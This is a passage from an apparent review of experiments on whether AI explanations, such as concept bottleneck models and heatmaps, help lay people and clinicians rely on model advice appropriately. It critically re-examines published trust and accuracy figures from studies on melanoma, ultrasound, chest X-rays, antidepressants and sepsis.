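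Each person judged ten items and received no feedback. One group had no support, a second saw only the model's answer, and a third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected. A fourth group could switch those concepts on or off and see whether the answer changed. The model was right about eight of the ten items.

| Support | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
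| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance. On sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but neither did significantly better than people who saw just the answer.

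The best evidence that concepts can make reliance more appropriate comes from the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the concepts judged 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% of people who saw only the answer. There were two possible answers, so judging one of these emails correctly meant rejecting the model's wrong advice. But the result is only just significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers drew the misclassified emails from a pool of six. They report no similar gain for the group that could edit the concepts, which saw the same information. Nor do they report one in the sparrow task for people who saw the concepts over those who saw only the answer.

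Overall trust scores did not differ significantly between the three groups with a model in either study. When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never edited a concept, they found a difference on one of the eight questions. Those who had edited were less inclined than the answer-only group to agree that the model could do the task better than a novice. The statement was true, since the model was right 80% of the time and people without support were right 76% and 73% of the time. Editing may have exposed the model's mistakes without giving people a better sense of how its accuracy compared with their own.

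About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (36% on emails and 35% on sparrows). The rest mostly edited in the right places. On sparrows, people changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. On emails, they changed 22% and 9%, so people in both studies left most concept errors uncorrected.

Excluding people who never edited raised the editable group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% among people who saw only the answer. Those who chose to edit may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no comparable difference on emails.

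They conclude that concept bottleneck models are more likely to help when people are unsure of the answer themselves, the concepts are objective and easy to recognise, and people actively use the editing feature. The first two conditions are hard to separate on this evidence. The sparrow task was less familiar than the email task and also had clearer concepts, so either difference could explain why editing seemed to help more there.

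Bogani and colleagues also explored whether wrong concepts make people less likely to accept right answers. This matters because *ReCAP* found that correct diagnoses from medical images often come with concept errors. They looked only at sparrows that the model had identified correctly. Among people who couldn't edit the concepts, each additional concept error multiplied the odds of accepting the model's answer by 0.72. Among people who could, the odds rose slightly. Neither trend differed significantly from zero, but the difference between them was significant (p = 0.042). No image had more than two concept errors, so this is only weak evidence that correcting an error may stop it from discrediting a right answer.

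### Agreement at the card table

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) varied both the model's accuracy and its explanations in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Alongside a study of dermatologists, they had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model. Its concepts were descriptions of the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. The model recommended the best move 98.9% of the time for half the players and 81.3% of the time for the other half. Within each half, some players saw only the recommended move, some also saw the concepts, and some could edit the concepts with sliders, with or without saliency maps.

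Seeing the concepts raised agreement with the accurate model from 79.8% to 84.5%, and with the less accurate one from 70.4% to 73.9%. Players also chose the best move more often, with accuracy rising from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the less accurate one. Both effects were significant in one-tailed tests (p = 0.036 for agreement and 0.042 for accuracy), but each group had only 13 people.

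Without an explanation, players agreed with the better model 9.4 percentage points more often than with the worse one. With concepts, the gap was 10.6 points. The concepts therefore seem to have made players more willing to follow either model, but not much more responsive to which one they had. Greater agreement was still useful, because players were overruling a nearly perfect model about a fifth of the time.

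Players agreed with the model more often on moves where they had edited a concept (86.7%, compared with 77.1% on other moves), but editing did not significantly improve their accuracy. In the groups without saliency maps, players with the accurate model were right 83.8% of the time when they edited and 86.6% when they could have edited but didn't. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing can lead to over-trust.

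The way they measured agreement weakens this conclusion. They counted players as agreeing if their move matched any recommendation the model displayed for it, including those that followed the player's edits. If we count only the model's first recommendation, players agreed on 76.7% of the moves where they made edits, about the same as on the others. The whole increase comes from recommendations that the players' own edits produced. The model may have persuaded some players, but others may have adjusted the sliders until it recommended the move they already wanted.

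### The average over many studies

The form of an explanation can also affect reliance. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactual explanations that gave a single value with ones that gave an interval. Only the intervals significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation. This effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features of the case from participants, because people in every group then followed the AI most of the time.

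In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call it moderate in the abstract and weak in the results. Weak is the better description, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Results also varied across the studies by much more than chance would explain. Atf and Lewis's estimate of this spread implies that the true correlation ranges from about zero in some settings to almost 0.4 in others.

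Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the rest used interviews and observation. The average is therefore weak evidence about reliance. It also can't establish whether explanations caused the trust, because people who already like a system may judge its explanations more generously.

Atf and Lewis distinguish trust from trustworthiness, but their pooled figure doesn't take into account how good the models were, so it also can't show whether the trust was warranted. If explanations worked perfectly, increasing trust in good models and reducing it in bad ones, a review that included enough of both could find no correlation between explanations and trust.

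## Do clinicians trust models more when they explain themselves in clinical terms?

The people who priced apartments and identified sparrows had little expert knowledge to check an explanation against. A dermatologist knows which features of a mole suggest cancer, and so can check an explanation that lists the features a model has detected. On Jacovi and colleagues' account, explanations are most likely to produce warranted trust when users have the expertise to check them.

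*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that explanations in clinical terms raise trust. In the experiment, 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, tried to tell melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles) with a model's advice. When the advice came with reasons in dermatologists' own terms, their trust ratings rose by an average of 17.5% and their confidence in their diagnoses rose by 12.3%, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

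### A model that counts signs of melanoma

To build the model, Chanda and colleagues asked 14 dermatologists to annotate 3,611 close-up images of melanomas and nevi. The dermatologists knew the correct diagnosis. They chose the criteria that supported it from a list and marked where each one appeared in the image. The melanoma criteria included grey patterns, white lines, and black dots at the edge of the lesion. A neural network then learned to predict these criteria. Under a fixed rule, the model diagnoses melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma criteria, and nevus otherwise.

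This is a concept bottleneck model whose last step is easy to follow, but the part that detects the criteria is still a black box. Clinicians also saw outlines around the regions that mattered most for each criterion. These outlines are post hoc explanations produced by a saliency method called Grad-CAM. The researchers had trained the network to make its saliency maps overlap with the dermatologists' marks, so the overlap is not independent evidence that the network reasons like an expert.

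Using the criteria didn't make the model less accurate. It had a balanced accuracy of 81% on the test images, compared with 80% for an ordinary network trained only on diagnoses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages of melanomas and nevi identified correctly.

The experiment had three phases at least two weeks apart. In the first, clinicians diagnosed about 15 lesions unaided and chose criteria from the same list to justify each diagnosis. Seven more clinicians joined in the second phase, when everyone saw the model's diagnosis of each lesion. In the third, they also saw the model's criteria and outlines. The lesions were the same in every phase, but the researchers didn't tell the clinicians this. In both phases with the model, clinicians knew how often it was right about melanomas and about nevi, and rated their trust in each piece of advice from 1 to 10.

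| Measure | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average trust (1–10) | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Average confidence (1–10) | 7.5 | 7.8 |

The clinicians had scored 66.2% unaided. The model's diagnosis alone added about six points, and the explanation added less than one more, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Agreement with the model rose significantly overall. Agreement with wrong advice rose more, but not significantly, because there were fewer such cases. The confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so a substantial increase in over-reliance remains possible.

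### How much did trust rise?

The last two rows of the table combine averages that Chanda and colleagues report separately for confident and uncertain predictions. They imply that trust rose by about 0.23 points on the ten-point scale, or 3.5%, not 17.5%. The larger figure is probably the average of the percentage changes for individual images, which exaggerates increases. If a clinician's rating goes from 5 to 10 for one lesion (+100%) and from 10 to 5 for another (−50%), the average change is +25%, although the average rating is unchanged. Calculated from the combined averages, the rise in confidence is also about 3.5%, not 12.3%.

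Chanda and colleagues report that both increases were highly significant (p < 0.0001). But their test treated 1,714 pairs of ratings as independent when they came from only 116 people, so it probably overstates the certainty.

Trust depended much more on whether the clinician agreed with the model's diagnosis. Over the two phases with the model, the average trust rating was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they didn't, a gap about twelve times as large as the rise that came with explanations. Some of these ratings may just reflect that the clinician had reached the same answer. Agreement was also 2.4 percentage points higher in the third phase, which, given these average ratings, would alone account for more than a quarter of the rise in trust.

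Clinicians also did not trust the model more when it had strong evidence. The only sign of reliability in the explanations was whether the evidence for a criterion was strong or weak. Average trust was 6.95 when the model had strong evidence for at least one criterion and 6.96 when it had strong evidence for none. The researchers had adjusted the model's certainty scores to reflect how often it was right, so trust that matched the model's reliability would have been lower when it had no strong evidence.

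### Could the order of the phases explain the gain?

Every clinician saw the explanations last. By then they had seen the model's diagnoses once, and nearly all had seen each lesion twice. They may have trusted the advice more because it was familiar, or felt surer of their diagnoses because they had practised. They had also received a video on how to read the explanations, and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The study had no group that saw the diagnoses twice without explanations, so we can't tell how much ratings would have risen without them.

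One result suggests that order isn't the only factor. Chanda and colleagues compared the criteria each clinician had chosen in the first phase with the model's. When both had diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the advice more if their criteria overlapped more with the model's (a correlation of 0.23). Familiarity alone would not produce this pattern. In the second phase, before clinicians had seen the model's criteria, trust was not significantly correlated with overlap. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because clinicians and the model choose the same criteria in easy cases, where clinicians would trust the advice anyway.

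That check pooled melanomas and nevi, and the correlation was only 0.087 even with explanations. So the content of the explanations probably affected trust in melanoma diagnoses, but the experiment can't show how much of the average rise it caused.

### A small gain in accuracy

A follow-up study did find that dermatologists became more accurate with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions each while researchers tracked their eye movements. They first saw only the model's diagnosis, and at least two weeks later saw the same lesions with explanations. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or about one more correct answer for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. Among the 25 who took part on site,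 with a more precise eye tracker, the gain was 2.3 percentage points and not statistically significant.

The researchers suggest several reasons why this study found a gain and the earlier one did not. The model was more accurate, clinicians didn't have to rate their trust and confidence, and they saw only the explanation the model was most certain of. But the order was fixed again, so practice could account for some or all of the 2.8 points. The researchers cite evidence, mostly from radiology, that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but they acknowledge that the first reading may have influenced the second.

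The new model's explanations were also less closely tied to its diagnoses. The researchers gave the network a separate output for the diagnosis so that it could learn from images without annotations. The criteria therefore no longer determine the diagnosis, as they did under the two-criteria rule. A dermatologist could find that a displayed criterion was absent and still not know whether the diagnosis depended on it. If the gain in accuracy is real, it didn't require the kind of explanation a true bottleneck model provides.

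The study tracked dermatologists' eye movements but didn't measure trust. With the diagnosis alone, their eyes stopped on 14.2 points per case when they agreed with the model and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the figures rose to 16.7 and 22.7, perhaps only because there was more on the screen to look at. In both phases, dermatologists examined cases more closely when they disagreed with the model. Doctors may therefore give the least scrutiny to wrong advice that matches their own mistake. Trials with deliberately wrong advice can test this danger more directly.

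### Confidence without more trust

Nicolson and colleagues used the same sequence of phases, and trust did not rise. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a pregnancy from 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanations, from a prototype model, showed similar parts of training images.

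The model's predictions reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. With explanations, it fell to 14.3, but this change was not significant. The researchers' test (p = 0.6) treated the two stages as if different people had taken part. Comparing each clinician's results across the two stages is more sensitive, and gives a p-value of about 0.35 from the published changes. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by adopting its estimates.

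Average confidence rose slightly with explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale (p = 0.014). Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10. Neither change was significant, and ten people are too few to rule out a modest rise in trust. Weight of advice also changed little, from 0.65 to 0.71. The clinicians' comfort with using such algorithms in their own practice fell from 4.3 at the start of the study to 3.5 at the end.

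Some clinicians may have become more confident just because they were doing the task for the third time. But Nicolson and colleagues found that those who called the explanations helpful gave more high ratings and more low ones, which suggests that they were using the explanations to work out which of their estimates were sound.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of order. Their assistant, AICare, predicts whether a dialysis patient will die within a year, or whether a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth early. It plots the patient's risk over time, lists the measurements that contributed most, and adds a summary written by a language model. The importance scores come from inside the network, but the summary is post hoc. Zhu and colleagues call the system interpretable,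 though nobody could follow its whole computation the way a loan officer follows a scorecard.

Thirteen nephrology staff and students and three obstetricians each judged five cases with AICare and five without. Nine used AICare first and seven used it second. Participants were more confident with AICare (3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.29 without it; p = 0.018) and found the work less demanding. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight people, who got 29 of 40 cases right with AICare and 25 of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

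The study compared AICare with no AI at all, so the predictions alone might have produced the extra confidence. Participants rated their trust in AICare at 5.18 out of 7, but they rated it only once and had no version without explanations to compare it with, so the rating can't show whether transparency increased trust. The three obstetricians gave the lowest ratings, averaging 4.42, and their model was also the weaker of the two at ranking patients by risk. Lower trust in a weaker model is consistent with warranted trust, but three people from a different specialty are very weak evidence for it.

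### How much clinicians differ

Average results can hide opposite reactions. The table shows four of the ten clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study. An estimate counts as agreeing with the model if it fell within the model's predicted range of about two weeks.

| Clinician | Agreement with prediction only | Agreement with explanation | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 98% | −7.1 days |
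| B | 29% | 37% | −7.1 days |
| C | 100% | 100% | +0.4 days |
| D | 97% | 69% | +4.4 days |

Clinician A wrote that seeing which regions the model used had improved "my level of trust and understanding", and began to follow its predictions almost every time. Clinician B still rarely agreed with the model, but used the highlighted regions to decide where to look. Clinician C already followed every prediction, and felt that proof of accuracy was enough explanation for anyone. Clinician D lost interest in the model after seeing its explanations, and stopped revealing its predictions. Because the model was more accurate than the clinicians, this loss of trust made D's estimates worse.

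Six of the ten clinicians improved with explanations and four got worse. Nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit. But clinicians whose errors fell tended to say afterwards that the explanations had helped (the correlation between rated helpfulness and change in error was −0.74).

Specialists also disagree about which explanations they want. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025), five gastroenterologists gave written opinions on explanations of a network that detects abnormalities in images of the gut. The options included ordinary heatmaps, separate heatmaps for the concepts "polyp" and "instrument", and scores for how much each concept mattered across many images. Four of the five were positive about receiving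 explanations, but no two gave the same preference. One wanted ordinary heatmaps because they were simple, another wanted three methods together, and a third wanted no explanations during procedures. Several thought the concept heatmaps contained too much information for clinical use. The study didn't measure trust or diagnostic accuracy, so it can't show whether the explanations these specialists preferred would have helped them.

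### When doctors can correct the model

A clinician who disagrees with an explanation could in principle correct it. Alongside their Blackjack experiment, Furby and colleagues gave 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology a concept bottleneck model with 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Each doctor diagnosed ten skin lesions and could change the concepts to see whether the model's diagnosis changed. The model diagnosed seven of the ten correctly.

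Doctors' diagnoses matched the model's 82% of the time when they left the concepts unchanged, and matched its original diagnosis 66% of the time when they changed at least one. Furby and colleagues conclude that doctors who made no corrections over-trusted the model, and that making corrections helped align trust with the model's 70% accuracy.

The data don't support such a strong conclusion. The 82% agreement rate covers the 88 lesions for which a doctor made no changes, and some of these doctors made changes on other lesions. Doctors probably changed concepts more often when the model looked wrong, in which case they would have agreed with it less on those lesions even if the changes had no effect. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy isn't evidence of calibration either, because it doesn't show whether the answers doctors rejected were incorrect.

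The doctors' 78% accuracy is more informative, because it means they must have overruled some of the model's mistakes. Doctors who made corrections were about as accurate as those who made none (78.6% and 78.0%). Every doctor saw the concepts, so the study can't show whether the concepts helped them spot the mistakes.

Doctors' corrections often made the concepts more accurate but didn't generally make the model's diagnoses more accurate, as Koh and colleagues' simulation on knee X-rays might have led one to expect. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model gave little weight to the concepts that doctors considered important. A doctor who corrects a concept and sees the same diagnosis has learned something about how the model works, but may reasonably wonder what the diagnosis is based on.

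### How typical are these results?

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies published up to March 2023, before any of those above. The reviewers screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five of them and had no effect in three. In the other two, the effect varied with factors such as the form of the explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

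The five positive results are weaker evidence than they first appear. In one study, 70% of the pathologists said that explanations had increased their trust. Another also relied on clinicians' own reports, and did not state clearly how many clinicians took part. A survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan found that they were more inclined to trust and use AI if they thought its results were more comprehensible, but this finding concerns their perceptions, not the effect of any particular explanation.

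In one of the larger experiments in the review, 223 physicians received advice on chest X-rays, with or without marks showing the relevant area. The marks made little difference to how much they trusted the advice or how useful they found it. Physicians without specialist radiology training diagnosed more accurately with the marks (p = 0.042), but radiologists did not. As in the 2025 melanoma study, an explanation may help a doctor find something in an image whether or not it changes the doctor's attitude to the model.

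Evidence on what experts do with advice is even scarcer, since nearly all the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review used lay people or crowd workers. Chanda and colleagues' first study is one of the larger ones with clinicians, and it found higher trust and unchanged accuracy, which is consistent with the earlier research. But the newer studies described above either showed every clinician the explanations last or didn't test the model without explanations for comparison.

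### Explanations that match the clinician's reasoning

The studies differ in specialty, model and method, but across them clinicians seem to trust a model more when its reasons resemble their own. The most direct evidence comes from melanoma diagnosis, where clinicians' trust correlated with how much their criteria overlapped with the model's. The correlation was 0.23, however, so overlap accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

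For nevi, the correlation was slightly negative. The most common explanation for these lesions was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. One of the 14 annotators had used this label for most nevi, the network had learned to do the same, and many clinicians in the experiment disagreed with the label. An explanation in clinical terms can still seem unfamiliar if it reflects one colleague's habits. Dermatologists also differ a good deal in the criteria they choose. On a scale from 0 (no shared criteria) to 1 (identical lists), the average overlap between two clinicians looking at the same lesion was 0.28, about the same as the 0.27 between a clinician and the model.

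Nicolson and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus and checking the measurements against a growth chart. The model instead showed them that one image looked like another, sometimes with highlights on a different part of the head. None of them had used heatmaps to analyse images before. One found the explanations "very confusing" because the highlighted regions were often unrelated to the image being judged. The researchers didn't test whether a more familiar format would have worked better, so this remains a hypothesis.

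Zhu and colleagues' interviews suggest that clinicians can trust a model whose reasons differ from their own, as long as those reasons are medically believable. One physician, who usually focused on albumin and potassium, said that AICare's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone "opened up my thinking". Other reasons undermined trust. A chief physician distrusted the system when it prioritized cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, in a context where that contradicted conventional knowledge. Another objected that the written summary had flagged digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none.

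This last reaction was justified, because the summary was wrong. Cystatin C is harder to judge, since a model may find a real pattern that medicine hasn't yet recognised, or a false one like the apparent benefit of asthma in pneumonia patients. A clinician who rejects every unfamiliar reason will reject the real patterns along with the false ones. A gastroenterologist in Storås and colleagues' study also worried that a heatmap highlighting an unexpected area could lower a doctor's trust in a model that was right.

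Familiar explanations can also mislead, because doctors who judge them by plausibility may not notice when something is missing. The network in the gastroenterology study associated medical instruments with healthy tissue. When the researchers pasted instruments into images of diseased tissue, its accuracy on those images fell from 94% to 78%. Only two of the five specialists liked the concept heatmaps, which had pointed to this fault. Three liked the concept scores, which indicated that polyps mattered and instruments didn't, as a gastroenterologist would expect.

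## Do explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad?

A familiar-sounding explanation is a good reason to trust a model's advice only if it would have sounded wrong had the advice been wrong. Researchers can test this by including some wrong advice in an experiment. If explanations help clinicians judge when to trust the model, clinicians who see them should reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. So far, explanations have sometimes helped clinicians use good advice but have done little to stop them from following bad advice.

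### Deliberately biased models

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the largest tests, a trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause in each case.

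The clinicians judged two cases on their own and six with a model's predictions. In three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three they came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

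Without any advice, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far it rose or fell with each kind of advice.

| Advice | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet clinicians who saw them did only 2.3 points better (from unrounded figures) than those who saw the biased predictions alone. The confidence interval for that difference is −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps might have undone nearly two thirds of the harm from the biased predictions, or made it slightly worse.

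Biased advice lowered accuracy much more than standard advice raised it. Based on these figures, a hospital that showed only the predictions would lose accuracy overall if more than about one in five cases came with biased advice.

### Sorting decisions by whether the model was right

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons and trainees to judge from brain scans whether a tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower grade. For each scan, the doctors answered first on their own, then after seeing the model's prediction, and again after seeing a heatmap explaining the prediction.

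Average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap as well. The last increase could easily be chance (p = 0.35), and the model alone scored 88.0%. The published counts also show how often doctors were correct when the model was right and when it was wrong:

| Stage | Model right (670 decisions) | Model wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 86.0% | 56.2% |
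| With prediction | 91.3% | 47.2% |
| With prediction and heatmap | 91.9% | 48.3% |

Correct predictions helped doctors and wrong ones misled them, and the heatmap barely changed either effect. In 47 decisions, the doctor and the model were both wrong after the doctor had seen the prediction. The heatmap led doctors to correct three of these. In another 42, the doctor had rightly rejected the model's answer, but two of these doctors switched to it after seeing the heatmap.

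The doctors had already answered twice, so they may have been reluctant to change their minds again. This design could therefore understate the effect heatmaps would have if doctors saw them along with the prediction.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, compared several kinds of explanation. They asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to read 17 descriptions of patients with depression and choose a drug for each. Twelve descriptions came with a recommendation, which was good in eight cases and poor in four. The researchers made up the recommendations and attributed each to a different model, so that clinicians couldn't learn how reliable any one model was.

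Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with a placebo explanation, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The remaining explanations either listed four features of the patient's history or gave prescribing rules from specialists, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Each of the clinicians' choices scored 0, 0.5 or 1, based on ratings by five experts. The average score without advice was 0.357.

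| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient's features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Only one of these eight scores differed significantly from the score without advice, the 0.262 for wrong advice with a list of the patient's features. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse. But testing that requires comparing the 0.262 with the 0.298 for wrong advice without an explanation, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Clinicians resisted wrong advice best when it came with prescribing rules, the explanation closest to their own reasoning, but this advantage could also be due to chance.

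Clinicians also made little use of the good advice. Always choosing the recommended drug would have scored 0.667, but clinicians averaged 0.356 with advice, almost the same as without it. They lost far more points by ignoring correct recommendations than by following wrong ones.

### Explanations of correct advice

When all the advice is correct, explanations look more useful. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review that tested marks on chest X-rays. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among internal and emergency medicine physicians, and by 3.4 points among radiologists. Only the larger gain was statistically significant, but the gains differ by 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way (estimated from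 the published p-values), so the experiment doesn't show that radiologists benefit less.

Since the advice was never wrong, anything that made physicians follow it more would have improved their accuracy, even an explanation that was merely persuasive. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation, which it acknowledges by recommending that future work include incorrect advice.

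*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) covers 45 studies. In one of them, a chest X-ray experiment, 220 physicians each judged eight cases, usually six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the image that supported the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the condition next to the patient's, much as a prototype model might show it. Radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation to imitate a good AI system.

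When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were right in 92.8% of cases, compared with 85.3% for those who saw example images. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with example images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither kind of explanation enabled physicians to reject most of the bad advice. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better or worse than none.

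The benefit of boxes also depended on the physician's specialty and the AI's confidence score. When the advice was correct, physicians who weren't radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only if the score was high, whereas radiologists did so only if it was low. Perhaps a precise box and a high score persuaded the less specialised physicians, while radiologists were sceptical of low-confidence advice that came with only a similar image.

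### What clinicians say about explanations

In the chest X-ray experiment, the kind of explanation affected physicians' accuracy but had no significant effect on their confidence or on how useful they found the advice. Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment were about as confident after wrong advice (3.62 out of 5) as after right advice (3.65). They rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful, so they may have sensed that something was wrong, but not strongly enough to keep the advice from harming their decisions.

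In that experiment, clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful. Yet those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those who were not at all familiar with it. A hospital that relied on a survey of these clinicians would have wrongly concluded that those who rated the advice most helpful were also the ones following it.

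In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested whether doctors' opinions of explanations predict how much they rely on them. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked them to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or those suggested doses with a list of the features that had mattered most.

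When doctors saw the AI's suggestion, the fluid doses they chose differed from those of doctors without advice by an average of 90 ml per hour. When they also saw an explanation, the average difference was 85 ml per hour. For the blood-pressure drug, the difference was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

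This experiment can't show whether the AI's influence was good for patients, because experts don't agree on the right doses. It also doesn't show that explanations never affect prescribing. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that doctors may already have been following the AI as much as they were willing to, or that a simple list of features was unpersuasive. Several doctors said the listed features didn't seem physiologically plausible.

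Information about accuracy had a clearer effect on stated trust. The neurosurgeons' average trust in the model rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw its test results, and was 6.6 after they used it with heatmaps. They may have based their trust on the test results, but nobody tested whether worse results would have lowered it.

### Why don't explanations expose errors?

Rudin objects that heatmaps show which parts of an image a model used, but not how it used them, and this objection applies to Jabbour's trial. Clinicians had to notice that the model was using the bones, realise that low bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was treating age as evidence of pneumonia. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

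The neurosurgeons had similar difficulties. One wondered whether a highlighted area meant dead tissue at the centre of the tumour, but a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere wasn't highlighted. "It's just confusing," the doctor said. Jin and colleagues had tested 16 explanation methods and chosen the one that most accurately reflected the model's decisions. Even a relatively faithful heatmap may therefore give doctors too little information to judge a prediction.

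Doctors also can't safely judge a prediction by whether its heatmap looks sensible. Jin and colleagues published four examples with the doctors' average ratings of how well each heatmap matched their clinical judgement. Heatmaps for two correct predictions scored 7.3 and 3.1 out of 10, while those for two wrong predictions scored 4.1 and 6.7. A wrong prediction can therefore come with a more convincing heatmap than a right one. The researchers picked these examples to show plausible and implausible explanations, so the examples don't establish how often plausibility is misleading.

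Based on interviews, *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports that one type of explanation helped radiologists check individual lesions, but not how the AI worked out the cancer's stage. This suggests that doctors may spot a false lesion more easily than a wrong stage based on real ones.

Clinicians may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which people followed advice more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. But the antidepressant experiment gives this idea little support. If the presence of an explanation were persuasive on its own, the placebo explanation should have raised scores when the advice was right and lowered them when it was wrong. The differences went the other way, though they were small enough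 to be due to chance.

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* suggests that well-designed explanations may partly make up for the trust a system loses by being unreliable. This could be dangerous in a hospital, because clinicians should trust an unreliable model less.

Time pressure could make any of these problems worse. Jackson and colleagues describe a study of lung cancer diagnosis in which time limits made doctors less accurate when they worked alone, but not when they had AI advice, because they relied on the advice more when time was short. Relying on it more helps if the advice is good, but doctors also have less time to check whether it is. In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians who saw boxes spent about 20 seconds on the advice whether it was right or wrong. They also adopted it faster than physicians who saw example images, even when it was wrong.

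Doctors also may not look for an explanation when they most need one. The neurosurgeons were more likely to want to see the heatmap when they disagreed with the model. But in 39 of the 89 decisions where the model was wrong, the doctor had already made the same mistake alone. If a hospital showed explanations only on request, many of these shared errors would probably go unexamined.

### How often do studies find over-reliance?

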